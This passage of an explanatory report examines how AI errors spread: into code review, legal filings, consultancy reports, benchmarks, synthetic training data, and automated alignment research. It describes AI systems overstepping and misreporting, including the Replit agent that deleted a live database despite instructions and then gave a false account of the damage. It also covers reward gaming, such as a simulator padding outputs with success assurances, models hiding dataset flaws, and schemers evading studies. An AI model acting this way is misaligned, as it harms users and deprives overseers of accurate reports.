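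The share of the company's changes that reverted earlier work fell slightly, though it should have risen if the company had followed the example in the table. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of submitted changes that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

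These results count against the idea that more output and less human review must quickly produce more visible failures. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the AI-written code may have had fewer defects. Human review may also have been catching fewer serious defects than the company assumed. The data are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

However, a company reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so these figures would miss defects that are hidden or slow to surface. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones from AI-written code. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop but that they cannot rule out some harm. They studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

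Review is declining elsewhere too, although not uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors probably cause it. The rate was below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

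Much of the extra code written with AI tools never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools had raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. The number of new apps rose moderately in four marketplaces, but total use did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to steps that still depend on people. Those steps may also stop some defects, so multiplying an error rate by the amount of code written would greatly overstate the harm to users.

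### What happens when people receive the work

Checking also depends on whether the recipient doubts the work. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied this by letting people consult an AI while they answered reasoning questions. Participants relied on it more than half the time, and those who used it were 10% more confident, according to the news site DIGIT. They did better than people without AI when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and they became more confident in the wrong answers too. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

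A professional who signs a report has more to lose than a participant in an experiment and may check more carefully. But when an AI is usually right, it can be sensible to accept any one of its answers without checking. People who do this routinely will miss the AI's occasional errors, and a long record of good answers gives them less reason to look for them.

Some recipients notice bad work and spend time repairing it. In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp Labs and Stanford published a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in *Harvard Business Review*. They asked about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. About 40% of respondents said they had received some in the previous month, and that each incident took almost two hours to deal with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per affected worker.

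That number is shaky because respondents estimated their own lost time and had to guess whether AI had produced the work. The survey also did not establish how much time they would have lost to colleagues' poor work without AI. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. ITPro's *‘LLMs are unreliable delegates’* mentions a much higher estimate of half a day a week. Both figures leave out bad work that recipients accepted as good, which causes them no trouble at the time but may create more for someone else later.

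### When one report feeds the next

An organisation that receives a finished report often cannot see the evidence behind it. Two small experiments on AI agents show why this matters.

In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers secretly altered an agent's notes at different points in its work. When they changed a fact partway through, the agent often noticed, because the search results that had established the fact were still in its context window. When they changed a fact recorded before the agent cleared its context, it never recovered, because it had nothing to compare the note with. The researchers report observations without rates, so the contrast is more informative than any single case.

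*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested what happened when an agent's record of completed bookings was corrupted. A false "done" entry caused the task to fail in all 12 runs where it was the only error, while a missing "done" entry caused failure in 7 of 14. This is probably because an agent may retry a step wrongly recorded as unfinished and discover the error, but has no reason to revisit a step marked as complete. Overclaiming produces false "done" entries. The researchers could repair almost all of the affected decisions using a separate, uncorrupted log of accepted bookings.

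A government department that receives a consultant's report is in a similar position to the agent after its context was cleared. If the report says the consultants reviewed all 40 contracts, the department plans on that basis. Its staff may then quote the report's conclusion in a briefing, and a minister may quote the briefing. Each document looks like a separate source, but they all rely on the same review, even if the consultants never read some of the contracts. Anyone can still trace the claim back to the consultants' files, but each new document makes that more work and gives people less reason to try.

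Similar problems arise when AI-written material enters the data and tests that developers use to build later models.

### Many organisations, few models

When institutions share an AI model, their errors are more likely to occur together, even if the expected number of errors stays the same. Imagine 100 town councils that each ask an AI what a new fire-safety rule requires, with a 1% chance of a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, an average of one council will get it wrong, and a council that does may discover the error by comparing answers with its neighbours. If all the councils use one model that gives everyone the same answer, the expected number of errors is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no council gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

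If councils use the same AI system, one that checks with its neighbours can find the same mistake there and take it as confirmation. AI reviewers that share blind spots have the same problem. But 100 councils have more chances than one to discover the mistake, and the developer can fix it for all of them at once.

There is little direct evidence of small errors adding up across institutions. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 117 entries in a court database that involved a US lawyer and named an AI tool. About 57 of them mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model. This shows that many lawyers used the same family of models, but it doesn't show that the models made the same mistake for each of them. Most entries in the database also don't identify the tool.

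### Invented cases in court

Those counts come from Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI made up, plus some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October, an increase of about five a day. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 individual errors in such cases. About 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

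In Mata v. Avianca, a well-known 2023 case, lawyers for a man suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the man's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

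A 2026 Louisiana case shows how someone can use a second AI pass in place of a needed check. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original decisions. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion.

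The mistakes also reach judges' own orders, which other people have to obey. In Mississippi, a law clerk used an AI tool on a draft order that temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited a decision that did not exist, invented parts of the law's text and attributed statements to fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The judge said the draft should never have been published and called the errors clerical. In October 2026, an appeals court cancelled a later injunction in the case and assigned a different judge. Its reasons included the AI errors and its holding that the first judge had disregarded the governing law.

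The AI's error and the human's failure are easy to separate in these cases. The model made a mistake by producing plausible citations for cases that don't exist, though the records do not show whether it was also trying to make its work look finished. The lawyers or clerks could have looked up each case in minutes. In Mata v. Avianca, the court sanctioned the lawyers not only for the invented cases but also for how they behaved after others raised the problem.

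Better tools reduce this risk but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that look up real documents before answering. The library also discusses how invented authorities appear in legal databases. Once a real court document mentions a fake case, researchers can find its name in the sources they would use to check it.

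The direct penalties have been modest. By Vaquill's count, the median penalty in US cases involving a lawyer was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000. These figures leave out most of the time that judges and opposing lawyers spent looking for cases that did not exist.

### Three failures outside the courts

In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm gave a government department a report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. After the department published it, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had issued a corrected version disclosing the use of an OpenAI model, and had agreed to refund the last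 instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's had caught the errors, and Rudge found them only because he knew the field.

Peer review missed similar errors at the NeurIPS conference. In January 2026, GPTZero said it had found at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting, or about 1% of them. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such findings. The conference replied, correctly, that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's research. No known decision went wrong because of these references, so the main harm was to readers' trust in the papers.

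In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a user's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The user, a technology investor named Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating its customers' test databases from their live ones.

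The agent was more responsible for this failure than the models were for the errors in the court cases, because it broke an explicit instruction and then gave a false account of the damage. But Replit had also given it the power to delete live data, and an instruction in a chat cannot reliably remove that power. Lemkin discovered the loss quickly because a missing database is obvious. If the agent had changed a few records instead, he might not have noticed until someone used them.

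### Errors that nobody found

All of these cases came to light because somebody checked. Courts are better at checking than most institutions, because an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes and anyone can search for a cited case. When a consultant writes a report for a client, there is usually no opponent reading it for mistakes.

Even in court, the known cases are only part of the total. The Volokh Conspiracy law blog post *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) explains that many invented citations probably go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all of those they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Charlotin's database could be growing because AI use is rising, because each filing contains more errors, or because more people are looking for them.

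Nobody has measured how many errors remain undiscovered, and the number discovered is not enough to estimate it. If the 2,184 entries were 80% of all such cases, about 550 would be missing; if they were 5%, more than 41,000 would be. To find out which is closer, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings that nobody had challenged.

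## How do errors in AI-made data and tests reach later models?

Developers now use AI systems to write training examples, simulate software for agents to practise on, build tests and grade answers. If this work contains errors, a later model may learn from wrong examples, practise in an environment that rewards a shortcut, outscore a better model on a faulty test, or pick up a grader's biases. OpenAI has traced its released models' habit of mentioning goblins to a faulty reward, whose effects spread through reused training data. Audits have found serious defects in three respected tests, but they don't show that any developer chose a worse model as a result. The evidence that models degrade when trained on each other's output comes mainly from experiments.

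### A question set that gave away part of the answer

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes having AIs build a set of multi-hop questions, which can only be answered by combining several facts. For example (not from the essay), "What is the capital of the country where the inventor of dynamite was born?" requires working out that Alfred Nobel invented dynamite and was born in Sweden. The first version of the set gave away an intermediate answer, as if this question had been "What is the capital of Sweden, where the inventor of dynamite was born?"

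When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and did not mention a problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the flaw at once. He has seen this in other dataset-building tasks too. He also found AIs reluctant to throw away a dataset that did not do what he had asked, and they would invent a reason to keep it, such as calling it a control.

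Greenblatt caught this error before it did any harm. As a test, the faulty set would have overstated how well models combine facts. As training data, it would have rewarded a model for looking up one fact when the developer wanted it to learn to find several.

### Wrong examples in the training data

For *X-Coder* (2026), researchers trained a model for programming contests on tasks, solutions and tests that AI systems had written. They set the expected test results by a vote among AI-written solutions. When they checked 150 random tasks by hand, the reference solution and the expected test results were wrong in 12.7% of them, and one task in ten was not well defined.

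Almost all of the wrong test results (94%) came from tasks that lacked a standard format for input and output and whose tests expected an empty answer. The researchers added a simple filter that rejects such tests. By rough arithmetic, that would leave wrong test results in about one of the remaining 130 or so tasks, although the sample is too small to be precise. The filter does not deal with every wrong solution or unclear task, and a vote cannot catch a mistake that most of the voters share.

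The harm from wrong examples depends on how people use the trained model. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) measured this harm for models that predict the properties of materials from values extracted from scientific papers. In a benchmark where 15% of the records were wrong, a model trained on the raw records was typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Cleaning the records first improved this to about 1.37, but the model trained on the raw records was still usable because most of those records were right.

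The errors did far more damage when someone searched the records for the best material, because an unusually large value is often a mistake. Even with 5% of the records wrong, 39% of the twenty largest values were errors. With 15% wrong, the share was 89%, and cleaning the records cut it to 1%.

The same study shows how errors in test data can hide errors in training data. Cleaning the training records reduced the model's true average error by 22%, but the reduction appeared to be only 16% when measured against uncleaned test records. A developer who took training and test data from the same faulty source would therefore underestimate the value of cleaning. The study's models are much simpler than language models, so the percentages may not carry over.

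*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports results for a language model trained to check mathematical solutions. The training data included invalid solutions, each with a proposed explanation of the error. Some of these explanations could be wrong, so the researchers trained the checker with and without an audit of them. On one set of problems, the audit raised the share of invalid solutions that the checker rejected from 84.8% to 89.6%. On two other sets, the share rose by 2.3 and 0.6 percentage points, and the 0.6-point gain is within the normal variation between runs.

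AI-built data can also be good. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) used agents to assemble research-level mathematics questions, then paid four PhD students to review some of them. At least 92.8% of the reviewed questions got the top mark on each of five aspects of clear, self-contained wording. But the students chose questions they felt familiar with, and rated the wording rather than any answers.

### A simulator that learned to report success

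Agents learn to use software by practising on it, but real software can be slow to set up, and some actions can't be undone. The Qwen team therefore trained a language model to simulate software (*Qwen-AgentWorld*, 2026). When an agent types a command or taps a button, the simulator predicts what a real terminal, website or phone would return.

During training, a judge model scored the simulator's predictions from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, including factuality and realism. The simulator learned to add assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

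Suppose an agent practises in such a simulator and submits a form with a required field left blank. Real software would return an error, but the simulator might confirm that the form was complete. The agent could then learn that it can skip required fields. A grader that checked the agent's report against the transcript would not catch the problem, because the false confirmation would be in the transcript.

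The Qwen team found the trick during development and took three measures against it. For some predictions, a program checked whether the result was exactly right, so assurances had no effect. Where the correct output was fully predictable, the judge gave credit only for an exact match. The team also separated the prediction from the simulator's reasoning, so that self-praise in the reasoning could not sway the judge.

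This shows that a simulator can learn to exploit its judge, but it doesn't show that agents trained in the simulator learned to do the same. Qwen reports that simulated practice improved agents more than real environments alone did. The evidence is stronger that faulty training rewards cause harm in general, as with o3's false claims.

### How a faulty test picks the wrong model

Developers use tests to decide which version of a model to release or develop further. A test might have 100 tasks, 10 of which a model can pass only by taking a shortcut, such as special-casing the test's input.

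| | Sound tasks solved (of 90) | Shortcuts taken (of 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 65 |

Model B wins 65 to 60, although model A is better at the work. If the developer builds its next model from B, or uses B to write training data, it also passes on whatever made B take the shortcuts.

The ranking changes only because B takes so many more shortcuts than A. In general, if a test has *k* such tasks, and A and B take the shortcut on shares *a* and *b* of them, B overtakes A when

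*k* × (*b* − *a*) > A's lead on the sound tasks

Here the left side is 10 × (1 − 0) = 10 and A's lead is 5. If A had taken six of the shortcuts, the left side would be 4, and A would win 66 to 65. Both scores would be inflated, but the developer would still choose the better model. A task that no model can pass lowers the maximum score but doesn't change the ranking.

So whether a faulty test misleads a developer depends on how many faults it has and how differently they affect the models.

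### Defects in trusted tests

Three audits published in 2026 found many faults in tests that AI developers widely used to measure progress.

| Test | Who made it | What the audit found | Main effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, from an earlier public set | Serious flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed | Too low, except for models that remember the answers |
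| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | About 30% of 731 public tasks broken | Too low on some tasks, too high on others |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with over 60 mathematicians | Errors in 42% of problems | Too low |

OpenAI took considerable care over SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set. The rate of flaws among the other 362 is unknown but probably lower, since models could usually solve them.

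Most of these faults made tests reject correct work. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

Such a test puts every model at the same disadvantage unless one of them has seen the answer. The problems are public and can end up in training data, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that appeared in the project's later release notes but not in the task. These tasks resemble the ten shortcuts in the example, although a model can reproduce a remembered answer without intending to cheat. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by only 6 percentage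 points in the previous six months.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks and a separate review by engineers found 249. Another audit, described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the project and got no reply.

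The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may reflect good work, because a broken test can still accept a correct solution. The fault most likely to reward careless work is a test that checks too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The agent review found this to be the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers found it in 9.4%.

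FrontierMath shows that expert authorship and peer review do not guarantee a sound test. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the set, reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate as 7%. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

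The early reviewers probably missed so many errors because solving one of these problems from scratch can take a specialist days. OpenAI funded the set and has access to much of it, but the problems were unpublished, so models were less likely to have been trained on ordinary web text containing the answers. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores and left rankings broadly similar. This should happen if the errors had lowered every model's score by about the same amount, and it suggests that a test can be quite faulty and still show which model is best.

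Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and the two coding sets draw on code and tests from real software projects, so these faults don't show that AI systems build worse tests than people do. AI systems also helped to find the faults in SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath. But if three engineers per problem missed this much, someone who only glances at an AI-built test would probably miss a lot too.

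Developers also use such tests in safety decisions. Anthropic used 45 of the harder SWE-bench Verified problems to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do long software tasks on its own. The model solved 21.24 on average, just under the threshold of 22.5. Two tests that wrongly rejected correct solutions would be enough to explain the shortfall. However, Anthropic had picked only problems it considered valid, and little depended on the result because it had already adopted the security measures tied to that threshold. For the next threshold, it relied mainly on a survey of its staff, because most of the automatic tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6.

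### Graders that pass on their preferences

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. A reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality caused this. The reward was supposed to identify good answers but also favoured creature metaphors. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

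The remaining third came from outside the personality that OpenAI had rewarded for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that a rewarded habit can spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. The reward makes the habit more common, so more of the reused outputs contain it, and training on them strengthens it further. OpenAI found the habit in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It shut off the personality in March and removed the faulty reward.

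Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to spot. A grader that gives slightly higher scores to confident conclusions could start the same loop without producing a strange word for users to notice. AI graders also tend to favour answers from models similar to themselves, which could strengthen this bias.

Some graders are easier to fool than others. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* mentions SALMON, an assistant that learned to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. The paper also cites an experiment in which persuasive text with no answer won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4, though more carefully structured attacks did better.

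### When models train on other models' output

Training on AI-written data can cause harm even if no single example is wrong. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. The text got worse and rare content disappeared first, an effect they called model collapse.

When models train on other models' output, rare content disappears first because a sample can miss it by chance. Suppose 1% of real medical reports describe an unusual disease, and a model that has learned this rate writes 100 new reports. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model trains only on those reports, it may never learn that the disease exists, and neither will any model trained on its output. Real training sets are much larger,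 but they also contain facts that appear only a few times.

However, developers usually keep their real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation, their model degraded only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When each generation's output was added to all the earlier data, the error never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. The paper's experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when data accumulated.

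This makes complete collapse unlikely in ordinary development, but AI-written data may still cause some damage. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Whether AI-made data is good enough also depends on what people would use instead. In the interviews for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), one practitioner said that synthetic examples based on a few real ones cluster around those few and miss the boundaries between categories. Another trusted simulated depth measurements more than real outdoor ones, because the real ones were unreliable.

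Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A model trained to behave badly could pass on some of that behaviour in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

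The effect appeared only when the two models had the same or a closely matched starting point. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared internal structure, which means that a small adjustment that makes one imitate the other's numbers also moves it towards the other's preferences. If a tendency to oversell work spreads like this, a developer could delete every false report from a model's output and still pass the tendency on to the next version. So far this is only a possibility, since the experiments used traits that the researchers had deliberately given the first model.

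### Filtering, provenance and fresh data

Filters work well on errors with a recognisable pattern, such as the empty test results in *X-Coder*, but less well on errors that look like good data. Subliminal learning would get past a filter that checks only the content. A filter that relies on an AI judge also has the judge's weaknesses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* discarded about 31% of its candidate reasoning examples because even the best of three attempts did not score well enough. A judge that accepts false assurances could keep the wrong attempts.

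Provenance records show where each example came from, which model produced it and who checked it. A developer who discovers that one model's examples are faulty can use these records to find and remove all of them, and one who worries about subliminal learning can avoid data from a model with the same starting point as the one being trained. The records do not correct errors by themselves. Practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* apply different standards to the origin of training data and validation data.

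Fresh human data can restore rare cases that AI-written data has lost. Privately written tests make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering answers, which is why OpenAI plans to invest in them. But people make mistakes too, such as those in FrontierMath, so new human data still needs checking. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* recommends cleaning the test set first when an audit is meant to show that a model works on new cases. A test set is usually much smaller than the training data, and a developer needs a reliable one to tell whether any other repair has worked.

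## Why would careless errors be hard to see in safety research?

AI agents already do some AI safety research, and AI companies plan to give them much more. The results would help a company decide whether to deploy its next model. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, argue that such research could look convincing and be badly wrong even if no agent is scheming. Much of it is hard to check, and a company can't safely find out whether a model is dangerous by releasing it. Other researchers are more hopeful about safety work that experiments can test. The argument is mostly theoretical, because nobody has measured whether AI errors in safety research are harder to catch than human ones.

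### How each model would help to assess the next

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to find out whether they will. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research.

Many copies of the current model, Agent N, work with human researchers to find ways to align its successor, Agent N+1, and to test whether they have succeeded. The results go into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can do the work needed to align it.

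The assessment may be a long formal document or one person's judgement. Either way, it has to be calibrated, so that about 1% of the models judged to have a 1% chance of scheming are schemers. The company should not deploy the model unless the assessment also shows a low risk.

Early on, agents write code, run experiments and look for bad behaviour, while people choose the goals and decide what the results mean. Later, agents also invent research methods and write the assessments, and people act more like a funder reviewing the results of its grants. The final stage is the handoff, when people let AI systems do and judge most safety research because they can no longer check it themselves.

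Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent is not scheming, which rules out deliberate sabotage. They worry that the researchers could fail to align the next model but believe they had succeeded, and they set aside the case where the researchers know they have failed.

### The judgements behind an assessment

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so a second reviewer may make the same mistake as the first. A task can be easy to check even if it has no clear standard of success. For example, people are good at recognising a bus in a photograph, though nobody can write exact rules for doing it.

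They think an overall safety assessment depends on several of these. Suppose Agent N+1 tells the truth in 99% of a company's honesty tests. An agent can count the answers, but someone has to judge whether the model would also be honest when a lie could gain it something important and nobody could check. Researchers cannot observe that situation, so they rely on substitutes such as behavioural tests, readings of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to combine this evidence and decide which questions deserve more research.

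Tasks that look easy to check also involve judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to build test situations, how to interpret ambiguous transcripts and how to present the results. A careless agent could try ten versions of one situation and describe them as a broad search.

Science has often recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists generally believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works well where people can easily test ideas, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, a company might deploy a misaligned model before anyone found the mistake.

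### Why AI errors could be harder to catch than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that safety research done by humans also contains hidden errors, but they give four main reasons why errors in research done by AI may be harder to find.

Training on human approval selects for mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them.

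| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 |

The training helped, since reviewers now miss 17 errors instead of 26. But the number they catch fell by 88% and the number they miss by only 35%, so a company that judged progress by the errors its reviewers found would greatly overestimate the improvement. The example also assumes that training only removes errors, whereas in the 2024 experiment with time-limited judges, training made wrong answers more persuasive. Similarly, Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

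Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers are not used to looking for. An agent might save a test in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which lets the model under test work out that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that no reviewer would think to check.

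Another reason is that people might not be able to evaluate some arguments. A way of aligning a system much more capable than people might depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns that an agent has learned from more data than a person could read. The last reason is that errors can occur together. Copies of one model share their training and parameters, so they are more likely than a group of human researchers to have the same blind spots.

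Agents can also produce far more research than people can, which makes links between papers harder to spot. One bad choice could affect much of this research. For example, if an agent creates a faulty measure of honesty and other agents use it to improve their methods, all of their results will have the same fault.

### Ten studies with one flaw

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound within its limits. Suppose Agent N runs ten studies of whether Agent N+1 is scheming. Each study always clears a model that is not scheming, but also clears a schemer one time in three. Each clean result is therefore evidence of safety, because it is three times as likely from a model that is not scheming as from a schemer.

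If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten clear a schemer is

(1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049

and ten clean results favour "safe" by 59,049 to 1.

But perhaps all ten studies assume that a schemer would reveal its plans in its written reasoning, and the one-in-three chance of failure is the chance that this assumption is wrong. Then the studies all succeed or all fail together. The chance that all ten clear a schemer is still one in three, so ten clean results favour "safe" by only 3 to 1, the same as one clean result would.

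Real studies probably fall in between. The table includes two such cases, in which a shared flaw might make every study clear a schemer, but each study can also fail for its own reasons. In every row, a clean result from a single study is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is a schemer. The last column shows the probability that the model is a schemer after ten clean results, if the company began at even odds.

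| How the studies can fail | Combined odds of "safe" | Remaining chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw | About 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | About 10 to 1 | 9% |
| Only through a shared flaw | 3 to 1 | 25% |

If the chance of such a flaw is *q*, studies that share it can't raise the odds above 1/*q* to 1, however many there are. With a 10% chance, a thousand more studies of the same kind would leave the odds at about 10 to 1. One study with a different method and independent errors would raise them to 30 to 1.

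The numbers are illustrative, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem with ten papers that all rely on one theory of why models behave as they do. If the company treats the papers as independent, it will be far too confident.

Finding these links is also a hard-to-check task. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to connect, but some links appear only among three or more papers. For example, if someone flips two coins and sets a third to heads when they match and tails when they don't, any two of the three coins look unrelated, but together they determine the third. Links can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not would become unreliable at once.

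A company could try to avoid the problem by having an agent pick out a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Safety engineers in other industries sometimes map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This may help with known links, but the map can't include a shared assumption that nobody has noticed.

### Claims that nobody can safely test by trying

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the institute, describes a trade-off between how directly a test measures something and how safe the test is. Giving patients a new drug shows directly whether it works, but the patients may die if it doesn't. Testing the drug in a dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on people.

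Research on making AI more capable usually has useful tests between these extremes. A developer could train a trading agent with pretend money, then with a small amount of real money, and each step would give more direct feedback at more risk. Developers can eventually answer even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good, because a good idea improves benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that developers can usually get this feedback without a disaster, not that more capable AI is safe.

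The most direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and see whether it caused a catastrophe. Rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators is a safe alternative, but it measures the wrong thing. Griffin thinks the prospects for automated alignment research depend largely on whether researchers can find tests between these two.

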